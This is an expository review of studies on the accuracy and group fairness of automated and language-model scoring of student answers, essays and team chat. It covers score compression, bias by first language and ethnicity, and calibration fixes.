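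The study found neither biased accuracy nor distorted gaps for the questions with about 30,000 or about 1,000 answers from learners, but it found some cause for concern with only about 200. This suggests that the number of answers from a group matters as well as the group's share of the total. Balancing the training set by discarding answers can even make things worse. With 200 answers from learners, a balanced set would contain only 400 answers in total, which is very little for fine-tuning a neural network.

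The result for the middle group offers limited reassurance because it covers only five questions. Even if the machine had widened the gap on all five, the test of the gaps could not have reached the usual significance level of 0.05, however large the bias, because the probability of five changes in the same direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. The researchers could still have learned something from the size of the changes. A programme should also look at each question separately, since a wider gap on one question and a narrower gap on another offset each other in the average.

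The study builds on *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (2023), in which models trained on answers from only one gender widened the gaps between girls and boys, while models trained on both did better. Programmes therefore have good reason to train one model on answers from every group rather than build a separate model for each. But a mixed training set cannot remove bias already in the human scores.

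### Good physics in weak German

"English learner" is a rough category because it includes pupils who write well and leaves out native speakers who write badly. Measuring the quality of the language in each answer is more direct. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) did this with 116 answers by ninth-graders in Hamburg.

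The pupils had to explain why an astronaut in space whose radio has failed cannot make a colleague hear him by shouting, but can be heard faintly once their helmets touch. A good answer explains that sound cannot travel through empty space but can travel through the helmets. An expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding, regardless of how well the pupil had expressed it, and from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, regardless of whether the physics was right. Spelling and punctuation did not count. A second expert scored about a third of the answers and agreed closely with the first on both scales.

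The researchers compared the scores for understanding with those from eleven automated scorers. Nine combined one of three language models with one of three classifiers. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, received the scoring rules in a prompt. All eleven were more likely to score an answer too low if its language was weaker. One point less on the language scale multiplied the odds of underestimation by about 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the scorer, though not all of these effects were statistically significant. For example, if an answer has a 10 per cent chance of underestimation and no chance of overestimation, one point less raises the chance of underestimation to between 13 and 30 per cent. Better language did not lead to overestimation as consistently.

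Eleven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because all eleven scorers worked on the same 116 answers to one question. The nine trained scorers also had only about 104 answers to learn from at a time, and with so few, a model may well learn to associate polished language with good physics. But this can't explain the results for the two OpenAI models, since nobody trained them on these answers.

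This bias is the opposite of the one in the German PISA data, where machine scoring was more generous to pupils who spoke another language at home. Both results can be right, because home language is not the same as language quality, and a short answer about a text takes less writing skill than an explanation of sound. The human scores also differ. Feser and Tschisgale used an expert who had tried to ignore the language, whereas raters in a large survey may let it influence them slightly, as research on physics teachers shows can happen. If the PISA raters took points off for clumsy German and the machine did so less, the machine scores would look generous. The machine's difficulty with wrong answers, as in the example at the start, would produce the same pattern. Scores alone cannot separate these explanations, but a second panel of raters who saw the answers in corrected German could.

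### Half-right answers

Many pupils understand part of an idea, and their answers seem to be the hardest for machines to score. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, using two biology questions in Hebrew. One asked how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder, and the other asked the same about a lack of red blood cells. A good explanation had to include ten elements, and an expert marked each one as present or absent. The researchers then counted how many of the ten another rater marked differently.

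The other raters were a second expert, a BERT model fine-tuned on answers from 669 pupils, and three general language models, which got instructions and a few examples. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and GPT-4o was an older one. All of them scored answers from another 152 pupils. For the smoking question, the average number of disagreements was:

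| Elements present | Second expert | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.45 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

On complete answers, GPT-5.2 did as well as the second expert. On answers with six elements, it got almost three of the ten wrong.

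GPT-5.2 averaged 2.96 mistakes on partial answers, more than can be explained by the fact that a rater can both wrongly accept elements and miss them in such answers. On answers with no elements, it wrongly accepted 1.10 elements on average, and on complete answers it missed 0.09. If its chance of a mistake on each element did not depend on the rest of the answer, it would average at most 1.10 + 0.09 = 1.19 mistakes at any level. There were only about 14 answers per level on average, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern appeared on both questions. Something about partial answers makes each element harder to judge, perhaps because pupils hint at an idea without stating it.

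The models made fewer mistakes when they had more data from the task. On smoking answers with five elements, GPT-4o averaged 3.5 mistakes with two examples and 2.4 with ten, while the fine-tuned BERT model averaged 1.1. Claude was the best of the general models on the smoking question, but on the red blood cell question it averaged 3.9 mistakes and gave credit for more than five elements to answers that contained nothing correct. The instructions had been written for GPT-4o, and other wording might have suited Claude better. The second expert had worked on the rubric's data before, so the human agreement in this study is probably higher than in most classrooms.

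Gurin Schleifer and colleagues use the term quality-conditioned fairness for the requirement that a machine be equally accurate at every level of quality. They did not compare groups of pupils, but it is easy to see how uneven accuracy by quality becomes uneven accuracy by group. In two invented groups, a fifth of the answers contain no elements. In group A, another fifth contain six and the rest all ten. In group B, these shares are reversed. With the figures for GPT-5.2 in the table, the average number of mistakes is

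group A: 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 2.96 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.87

group B: 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.6 × 2.96 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.01

The machine makes more than twice as many mistakes on Group B's answers, although it treats equally good answers from both groups alike. The SMD will not show this difference if about as many of the mistakes are too generous as too harsh. If most are in one direction, the group's average score will shift too. The study did not report whether the mistakes on partial answers were mostly too generous or too harsh. A programme that finds lower agreement for a group should therefore compare answers of the same quality before attributing the gap to how the group writes. If the gap disappears, better scoring of partial answers will help the group more than a model adjusted for its language.

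The researchers suggest letting the machine score the answers it places at the top or bottom and sending the rest to people. This would direct human effort to where it is most useful, but the machine's own scores would determine which answers are in the middle. If it counts nine elements in an answer that has six, no one will read that answer. People would therefore also have to check a random sample of the answers placed at the top or bottom.

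## GPT-4o as an essay grader

Many teachers already use chatbots to mark pupils' writing. Two American studies examined how OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general language model, scores pupils from different backgrounds. Researchers at ETS found that the model took more points off essays by Asian Americans than essays by other pupils. The Learning Agency, which collects pupils' writing for research, found very little bias.

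### Two studies of one model

ETS researchers Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays that pupils in grades 8 to 12 wrote between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide, but no scored examples and no information about the writers. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reported the results from an unpublished draft dated June 2024.

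GPT-4o scored the essays much lower than the human raters did, with an average of 2.8 compared with 3.7. Asian American pupils had the highest average from human raters, 4.3, but their average from GPT-4o was 3.2, about 1.1 points lower. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic pupils. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three.

A testing programme that applied the ETS thresholds would reject these scores for every group. Adding 0.9 to each score would easily correct the uniform shift, but Asian American pupils would still be scored 0.2 points too low, about twice the subgroup limit if the standard deviation is around one point. Johnson and Zhang thought this extra loss unfair but could not explain it. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) describe accuracy as only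 one component of responsible use.

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, a Learning Agency study by Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), used about 5,200 essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. These essays had never been public, so their scores could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. The prompt contained one sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score. With this prompt, GPT-4o's average score was 3.10. The researchers classed the difference between its average and the human average as small or negligible in each group.

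But GPT-4o gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. According to the prompt, 0.61 per cent of essays had earned a 6, which would be about 30 in a set of this size. The researchers regard this bunching as a bigger problem than bias. They warn that it could still be unfair to pupils in historically low-scoring groups who write an excellent essay and do not get the score a teacher would have given.

Their verdict of "minimal" bias also depends on a lenient standard. They treated a difference as practically important only if it was at least half a standard deviation, five times the ETS limit for subgroups. By that standard, the extra loss of 0.2 points in the ETS study would not have counted. Several of their tests also compare GPT-4o's average scores between groups. For example, GPT-4o scored Black pupils 0.71 standard deviations below Asian pupils, but human raters also scored Black pupils lower,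 so this gap alone does not show whether GPT-4o added to the difference already present in the human scores.

### How bunched scores can cost one group more

When a machine gives weak essays too many points and strong essays too few, researchers speak of score compression. As in the research on spoken English, it can penalise a high-scoring group even if the machine detects nothing about who wrote an essay. Suppose GPT-4o's average score depends only on the human score H:

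GPT-4o score = 2.8 + b × (H − 3.7)

If the slope b were 1, everyone would lose 0.9 points. For Asian American pupils to go from 4.3 to 3.2, b has to be 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The average loss is then

loss = 0.9 + 0.33 × (H − 3.7)

At an average of 4.3, the formula gives 1.1 points. The formula is calculated from published averages and is not a finding of either study. The Asian American figures determined its slope, so its fit to those figures is no evidence that the explanation is right.

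The other groups can test whether compression is the only cause. If it were, groups with lower human averages would lose less. The ETS essays are half of a public collection called PERSUADE 2.0, so these groups' human averages can be estimated by subtracting the other half from the whole. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) gives group averages for the whole collection. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) gives them for the other half, 12,875 essays in which pupils responded to a source text.

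The best available figures for the actual score losses come from a reader's letter to The Hechinger Report. The reader calculated that GPT-4o's average score was 77 per cent of the human average for white pupils, 75 per cent for Asian American pupils, and 73 per cent for Black and Hispanic pupils.

| Pupils | Human average | Loss from compression alone | Loss from the reader's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
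| Asian American | 4.30 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| White | 3.76 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Black | 3.55 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 3.40 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Black and Hispanic pupils lost about 0.1 points more than they would have from compression alone, and white pupils lost slightly less. Compression can therefore explain the extra loss of Asian American pupils, but something else seems to have lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic pupils.

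This test is rough because it relies on a letter and on rounded averages, and one of the published averages is probably a misprint. Kwako and Ormerod report an average of 3.37 for Asian pupils in the whole collection, which is too low to fit ETS's 4.3, whereas 3.97 would fit. A better test would compare essays of equal quality from different groups and correct for errors in the human ratings.

The calculation also suggests why the two studies disagreed. In the half of PERSUADE that ETS did not use, Asian American pupils averaged 3.20, only about 0.3 points above the average for all pupils. The Learning Agency's essays come from a collection on the same topics as that half. With a slope of 0.67, Asian American pupils would lose only about 0.1 points more than average there, compared with 0.2 in the ETS essays. GPT-4o could therefore have scored the same way in both studies and produced a visible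 gap in only one. The sample essays in the Learning Agency's prompt may also have helped, but separating the two effects would require testing both prompts on the same essays.

Compression by itself meets the conditional definition of fairness, but it can still do harm, depending on how a school uses the scores. Compression mainly creates ties if the school only ranks its pupils. But if the school admitted everyone with at least a 5 to an advanced class, hardly anyone would qualify, because on the line above, an essay that human raters gave a 6 receives 4.3 on average. The group with the most strong writers would lose the most places.

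### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

Gaps between groups may instead arise because a language model infers a writer's background from the text and this affects the score. Burleigh and colleagues mention earlier research in which ChatGPT gave higher scores when the prompt described the pupil as Black or white than when it described the pupil as Hispanic or did not mention race. Pupils' essays do not normally come with such a label, so the model would have to infer race from the writing.

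Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain" instead of guessing.

GPT-4o was uncertain about the writer's gender for 92 per cent of the essays and right about most of the rest. On first language, it almost always gave an answer and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Because 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. On the topic of grades for extracurricular activities, GPT-4o made over 190 mistakes, but only 37 of the writers were non-native, so it must have mistaken more than 150 native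 speakers for non-native ones.

GPT-4o's scoring errors had little to do with the writer's gender. First language mattered more, but mainly in essays where GPT-4o had guessed it correctly. In those essays, first language explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in scoring errors among essays with the same human score, and errors were 0.21 points larger on average for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues found no significant bias across the whole data set where the guess was wrong.

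A scorer that reacts only to wording would show a larger score gap between the native and non-native writers whom GPT-4o correctly identified than between all native and non-native writers. The non-native writers it identified were probably those with the most visible traces of another language, and the native speakers it identified were probably the most fluent. A larger gap therefore does not establish that recognising non-native writers makes GPT-4o score them unfairly. The scoring session also contained no guess that could have influenced the score.

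Another weakness of the data is that two-thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning, a topic on which GPT-4o's errors differed from those on other topics. Topic may therefore explain some of the overall language effect. Within the distance-learning essays, first language still explained 9.3 per cent of the variation after correct guesses and 5.1 per cent after wrong ones, so mixing topics does not explain the whole pattern.

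The evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a writer's race is weaker. Badola and colleagues, all at ETS, showed GPT-4o five essays by pupils from one racial or ethnic group, asked it to infer the group, and then had it write new essays in the same style. GPT-4o had inferred the right group, out of five, for 34 per cent of the essays it wrote. Always answering "white" would have been right for 23 per cent, so even with five essays GPT-4o did only a little better than guessing. It rarely identified Hispanic pupils. Its low accuracy makes it less likely that the ETS result came from GPT-4o recognising Asian American writers, although a model can respond to features of a group's writing without being able to name the group.

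Kwako and Ormerod looked for information about pupils' backgrounds inside a scoring model. They fine-tuned XLNet, a neural network that can handle long texts, on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Its QWK with the human scores was 0.864, well above the 0.745 between two human raters. They then tried to predict these backgrounds from the internal values that XLNet used for scoring. The predictions were mostly poor, with a kappa of 0.4 or less, but kappa reached 0.75 for predicting whether the writer of a distance-learning essay was an English learner.

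Among pupils with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black pupils 0.07 lower than white pupils. Kwako and Ormerod concluded that the model slightly magnified differences in the human scores. As in the spoken English data, errors in the human ratings could produce much the same result. White pupils' human scores averaged 0.30 points higher than Black pupils'. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.745, even a perfect machine would appear to score Black pupils too low by about a quarter of that gap, which is 0.08 points or about 0.07 standard deviations. If the published scores combine two ratings, they are more reliable, and this apparent difference falls to about 0.04 standard deviations. At least half of the reported difference between Black and white pupils may therefore come from errors in the human ratings rather than from XLNet.

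### Padding, spelling and simple language

Researchers can also look for unfairness by changing something in an answer that should not matter and scoring it again. This avoids comparing groups whose essays differ in quality. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) used this method on 545 short answers from a test of personal and professional skills. In one question, students explained how two quarrelling friends could have planned a group project better. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series checked the answers for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression turned the results into a score from 1 to 5. Spelling and style are irrelevant to the skills this test measures.

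| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Description of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30 per cent of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 40 per cent of characters altered at random | 2.24 |
| Answer to a question about another skill | 1.69 |

GPT-4o handled padding much better than older scoring systems. An early version of e-rater rewarded repeated paragraphs, whereas GPT-4o lowered the score when an answer was repeated in full. A stock phrase still earned a small bonus, which would favour students coached to use such phrases.

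Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest version, written at a third-grade reading level, to 3.22 for the most complex. This difference is more than a quarter of a standard deviation, well above the limit for a subgroup, although Walsh and Ivan call the effects very small and they are small relative to the difference in language. A group of students who write in much plainer English than others could lose a third of a point for a quality the test is not supposed to measure. Some of that loss may be deserved, because simplifying an answer can remove part of its content.

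These results come from a single system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. About 80 per cent of the students in Walsh and Ivan's sample described their English as native or equivalent, so the experiment could not show how the system scores language learners. Random typing errors are also a poor imitation of how learners write. Feser and Tschisgale used real answers from German pupils and found that two OpenAI models were more likely to underestimate a pupil's physics when the language was weak.

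### Newer models

GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and much stronger models have since appeared. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 models, most of them recent, on ASAP 2.0 essays, with the rubric but no examples. Eighteen were open-weight models, which schools can run on their own computers. The best of these reached a QWK of 0.604 on 1,000 essays, short of 0.70. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and some new versions did worse than their predecessors.

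All 18 compressed the scale. They gave 97 per cent of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent for human raters. Essays with a human score of 1 received 2.15 on average and those with a 6 received 4.00, a rise of 0.37 points per point on the human scale. Errors in individual human ratings flatten this slope, but they largely cancel in group averages. Correcting for a reliability of 0.745 raises the slope to about 0.5, still flatter than the 0.67 that fits GPT-4o. At a slope of 0.5, a group 0.6 points above the overall average would lose 0.3 points more than the average pupil.

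Four models from Anthropic scored only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about as close to the human scores as two human raters are to each other. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5.1 is wide, from 0.588 to 0.853. In a typical sample of 50, only three or four essays have a human score of 5 or 6, too few to tell whether the strongest models still give too few top scores. Rangel and Davalos did not compare groups of pupils.

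A model could also disadvantage a group without identifying its members, by giving less credit for length than people do. Human scores correlated at 0.73 with essay length, but the open-weight models' scores typically correlated at only 0.42. The typical model scored the longest fifth of essays 0.78 points too low and the shortest fifth 0.52 points too high. Asian American pupils in PERSUADE wrote 504 words on average, compared with 427 for white pupils, so they would lose more than others from such a model. This effect overlaps with compression, because long essays also tend to have high scores.

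The models may not be wrong here. Longer essays often contain more reasons and evidence, but raters may also reward length for its own sake. In a comment on the Learning Agency's study, Dylan Wiliam objected that the analysis assumed the human scores were right, and pointed to research in which language models followed the rubric more closely than people did. If raters overvalue length, a model that does not will appear biased against groups who write long essays.

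Compression also occurs outside schools. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found it in all the models tested, which came from three companies, even with prompts designed to prevent it. The models agreed with one another most at the university where they agreed least with human markers. Two models may therefore make the same mistake, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

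Results for one model are a poor guide to results for another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared twelve models, including several versions of Claude, on essays in Portuguese and English. On the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian school-leaving exam, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human scores. Replacing a model with a newer one from the same company changed the average score by up to 133 points. A school that changed models between two years could mistake the shift in scores for a change in its pupils' writing.

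In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model and compared its scores across groups on 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven first languages. At every level of proficiency, the model favoured speakers of European languages and gave lower scores to speakers of East Asian languages. E-rater, by contrast, had scored test takers from China too high. Compression does not easily explain Gayed's result, since it would raise a group's scores at the low levels and lower them at the high levels. However, each level covers a range of ability, so some of the score difference within a level may reflect real differences in ability.

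### Examples, offsets and extra training essays

The easiest fix is a better prompt. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, had three language models score 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders. The basic prompt contained the task, the rubric and instructions to reason step by step. The fullest prompt added five scored essays and an instruction to act as an experienced rater of pupils this age. Huang and Wilson compared the models with PEG, a conventional scoring program trained on many earlier essays.

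| Scorer | QWK, basic prompt | QWK, full prompt | English learners, full prompt | Other pupils, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| PEG (no prompt) | 0.76 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The full prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement above the usual threshold of 0.70, but agreement was still lower for English learners with every scorer. GPT-4o's gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance, because the sample contained only about 216 learners.

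The fairest scorer again depended on the definition of fairness. PEG's errors were significantly larger for learners than for other pupils, while the language models' errors were not. But among pupils with the same human score, being a learner explained a significant 0.9 to 1.6 per cent of the variation in the language models' errors and no significant share of the variation in PEG's.

Including example essays in the prompt does not necessarily prevent score compression. The Learning Agency's prompt contained an example essay for the score of 6 and stated the share of essays that deserved that score, but GPT-4o never gave a 6.

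Another repair is to measure how much too low a model scores a small set of essays, then add that amount to every score. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) recommend such offsets in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* after testing five open-weight models. On essays by English learners, the best model scored grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. A programme would therefore need a separate offset for each quality it scores.

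Kucia and colleagues often needed only five or ten essays to detect that a model was too harsh, but estimating how many points to add to its scores takes more essays. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, ten essays give an estimate accurate to about half a point, and accuracy to a tenth of a point requires about 250 essays. Adding the same number of points to every score also can't spread out compressed scores or change the gaps between groups. Adding a different number for each group would remove those gaps but give equally good essays different scores, as with the speech scorer that used one model per language.

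Stretching the scale addresses compression. To undo a slope of 0.67, a programme multiplies each score's distance from the average by 1.5. On the GPT-4o figures, scores of 2, 3 and 4 would become 2.5, 4.0 and 5.5. This restores the group averages but enlarges every random error by half, and because the original scores are whole numbers, it leaves wide gaps between the new ones. Rangel and Davalos had a similar problem when they used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the scores of their best open-weight model. The model then gave a 5 or 6 to 53 per cent of the essays that deserved one, up from 9 per cent, but the share of essays on which it was at least two points off rose from 6.6 to 19.6 per cent.

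Combining three models with essay length worked much better, with a QWK of 0.758 and large errors on only 3.2 per cent of essays. Much of that agreement came from length, which reached a QWK of 0.688 without any language model, higher than any of the uncalibrated open-weight models.

Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter, and the effect on groups is a strong reason to follow that advice. In one of their fitted formulas, the score rises by 1.39 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the word count. Pupils from poorer families in PERSUADE wrote 367 words on average and other pupils 446. The length term alone would separate the two groups by

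1.39 × ln(446 / 367) ≈ 0.27 points

Agreement with human raters improves because they also give longer essays higher scores, perhaps partly for the wrong reasons.

When a model learns from scored essays, a programme can add essays from under-represented groups to the training set. Badola and colleagues did this with the essays that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written in the style of each group, leaving out those modelled on white pupils' writing. They trained a small neural network on these and real essays together. Without the generated essays, the network scored every group too high, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. Adding them reduced the difference to 0.09 or less in every group.

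This mostly reflects a change in the network's general leniency, although the researchers see it as a reduction in bias. White pupils' scores also moved closer to the human ones, even though nobody had added essays for them. The spread between the groups did not shrink. It was 0.03 standard deviations before the additions and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, depending on which artificial essays the network was trained on. Subtracting the same amount from every score would have corrected the leniency without any new essays.

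## Language models coding team chat: from codes to scores

Testers can assess teamwork by having several people solve a problem over text chat and then examining what each person wrote. Large tests have mostly avoided scoring free chat because people had to code every message by hand. In 2015, PISA had students chat with programmed partners by choosing from ready-made replies. ATC21S, an international project, let pairs of students chat freely but did not score the chat, partly because of the cost.

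In *Can ChatGPT Code Communication Data Fairly?*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could take over the coding without treating some groups differently. They first concluded that the model can code chat "accurately and fairly". In a revised version they replaced "fairly" with "consistently across subgroups", which is not a claim about score fairness. The final version, *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using LLM* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* with the subtitle "Consistency across Subgroups".

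### Five categories and three tasks

The coding scheme has five categories. The examples come from the instructions to GPT-4o.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining communication | greetings, feelings, technical trouble, anything that fits nowhere else | "my screen froze" |
| Staying on task | watching the time, steering the team | "hit next" |
| Eliciting information | asking for facts, strategies or opinions | "What did you try?" |
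| Sharing information | giving facts, strategies or opinions | "C=3" |
| Acknowledging | agreeing, disagreeing, building on an idea, offering a compromise | "You make a fair point" |

The data were 8,479 messages, or chat turns, from 431 people who worked in teams of four on one or more tasks. In Letter-to-Number, the team worked out which number each letter stood for. In Decision-Making, it chose the best apartment from a list, and each member knew only some of the facts. In Negotiation, it planned a fundraising event. Each option was worth a different amount to each member, and nobody got anything if the team failed to agree.

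Two trained people coded every message, and the researchers used the more expert coder's codes as the reference. Of the participants, 298 were White, 36 Hispanic, 35 Black and 32 Asian. The rest were multiracial or did not say.

The team already knew that GPT-4o's agreement with people depends on the task. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT*, had compared several OpenAI models on about 1,500 messages from each of five tasks. GPT-4o did best overall, with these kappas:

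| Task | Two humans | GPT-4o and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation (science) | 0.779 | 0.576 |
| Volcano (science) | 0.685 | 0.604 |
| Letter-to-Number | 0.739 | 0.728 |
| Decision-Making | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Negotiation | 0.527 | 0.612 |

The researchers think GPT-4o did worse on the two science tasks mainly because those tasks used a different coding scheme, derived mostly from theory. In the Volcano task, GPT-4o also did worse on messages with scientific terms. Its kappa was 0.629 for messages without such terms but only 0.179 for the 127 messages that contained one, while two humans reached 0.486 on those 127. If one group of students used more technical language than another, GPT-4o would code that group's messages less reliably, even if nothing else in the messages indicated who wrote them.

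Adding examples of GPT-4o's most frequent mistakes to the prompt helped only a little. Kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.637 on the Volcano task, but it did not improve on the Condensation task, where the mistakes moved to other categories.

### Checks for labels without an order

The most widely used check in the 2012 ETS framework compares average machine and human scores in each group. Averages are meaningless for categories because the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Suppose a programme numbers the five categories from 1 to 5 in the order of the table, and GPT-4o labels 10 of 100 messages "acknowledging" (5) where the expert chose "sharing information" (4). The average code rises by 0.10. If the programme had instead given "acknowledging" the number 1 and left "sharing information" at 4, the same mistakes would lower the average by 0.30. Correlation and QWK also fail because they depend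 on the distances between these numbers.

Hao and colleagues therefore use three checks based only on whether two raters chose the same category. GPT-4o should agree with the expert equally often in every group. Within each group, it should agree with the expert about as well as a second human does. Finally, agreement with the second human should differ between groups in the same pattern whether the other rater is the expert or GPT-4o.

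A simple comparison of percentages would be misleading because messages from the same person, or from the same team, tend to resemble one another. The researchers use a mixed-effects regression, which allows for this. Let Y be 1 if two raters agree on a message and 0 if they do not:

ln[P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] = β₀ + β₁·group + β₂·task + β₃·(group × task) + u + v

The left side is the log odds of agreement. The terms u and v are random effects for each person and each team, both with an average of zero. The coefficient β₁ is the difference between a group and the reference group (men or White participants) on the reference task, and the interaction β₃ is how much that difference changes on another task. A simpler version leaves out the task terms, so β₁ becomes the overall group difference.

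Hao and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the kappas with a clustered bootstrap. A computer draws people at random from the sample, with some drawn several times and others not at all, and takes all the messages of each person it draws. It calculates kappa for this new sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Drawing individual messages instead would treat 20 messages from one person as if 20 people had written them, and the interval would be too narrow.

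This method still does not account for differences between teams. In the regressions, agreement varied more between teams than between people, especially when both raters were human, so the published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### No overall difference, but a gap in one task

GPT-4o's agreement with the expert did not differ detectably by gender. Across all tasks, agreement was slightly higher for women (p = 0.37). The interval for this difference runs from about 1 percentage point lower to 3 points higher, which rules out a large difference for these tasks.

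The overall results by race were also reassuring, with no p-value below 0.70. They are less precise, and a gap of almost 5 percentage points for Black participants would still be compatible with the data. But the overall figure hid opposite differences on separate tasks. Adding the tasks to the regression produced an interaction between being Black and the Negotiation task (β = −0.748, p = 0.018). The kappas for that task were:

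| Participants | Messages | Two humans | GPT-4o and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,795 | 0.488 | 0.605 |
| Black | 253 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| Asian | 176 | 0.634 | 0.476 |

For Hispanic participants, who wrote only 106 messages on this task, GPT-4o's kappa with the expert was about 0.57, compared with 0.40 between two humans.

The interaction of −0.748 is the change in the gap between Black and White participants from the reference task to Negotiation. On the reference task, the regression estimate is 0.347 higher for Black participants than for White participants, so the gap in Negotiation is 0.347 − 0.748 = −0.401. For a typical person in a typical team, this means that GPT-4o agrees with the expert on 71 per cent of messages from White participants and 62 per cent from Black participants.

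Hao and colleagues name Letter-to-Number as the reference task, but the numbers fit Decision-Making better. In Decision-Making, GPT-4o's kappa with the expert was about 0.77 for Black and 0.69 for White participants, which matches the positive value of 0.347. In Letter-to-Number, the kappas were nearly equal. If Decision-Making was the reference, almost half of the interaction comes from high agreement on just 126 messages by Black participants. If Letter-to-Number were the reference, the interaction would be about −0.50. The 9-point gap in Negotiation is the same either way.

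### When the machine beats the human baseline for one group

Hao and colleagues do not consider the interaction a sign of bias against Black participants. GPT-4o agreed with the expert about as well as a second human did for Black participants, and much better than a second human did for White participants. They attribute the gap to this higher agreement for White participants, the reference group.

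Whether this makes the coding fair depends on how the results are used. If the codes only give people feedback on their teamwork, GPT-4o does no harm to Black participants and some good to White participants. When people compete for places, the difference in precision between groups matters. Suppose scores correlate at 0.8 with true skill in one group and at 0.6 in another, skills and scores have the same distribution in both, and a company interviews the top 10 per cent of scorers. A candidate whose skill is two standard deviations above average then has about a 70 per cent chance of an interview in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. If human coding had given both groups a correlation of 0.6, switching to machine coding would have made nobody in the second group worse off, but equally skilled people would no longer have equal chances.

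Two humans agreed about equally poorly on messages from Black and White participants, with kappas of 0.466 and 0.488, respectively. GPT-4o improved on this only for White participants. Hao and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that White participants' conversational style may have been closer to GPT-4o's training data. That would explain the improvement, but it is also the kind of bias the study was looking for.

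This explanation does not work for Asian participants. GPT-4o's kappa with the expert was 0.158 below the kappa between two humans, and no change in the White group can account for that. This is the largest shortfall against the human baseline in the table, although it was not statistically significant in the regression (p = 0.12). Over all three tasks, GPT-4o's kappa for Asian participants was about 0.67, compared with 0.75 between humans.

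The regressions also give a different picture of the human baseline from the kappas. They yield these rates of agreement in Negotiation for a typical person and team:

| Raters | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and second human | 64% | 69% | 70% |
| GPT-4o and expert | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-4o and second human | 65% | 59% | 68% |

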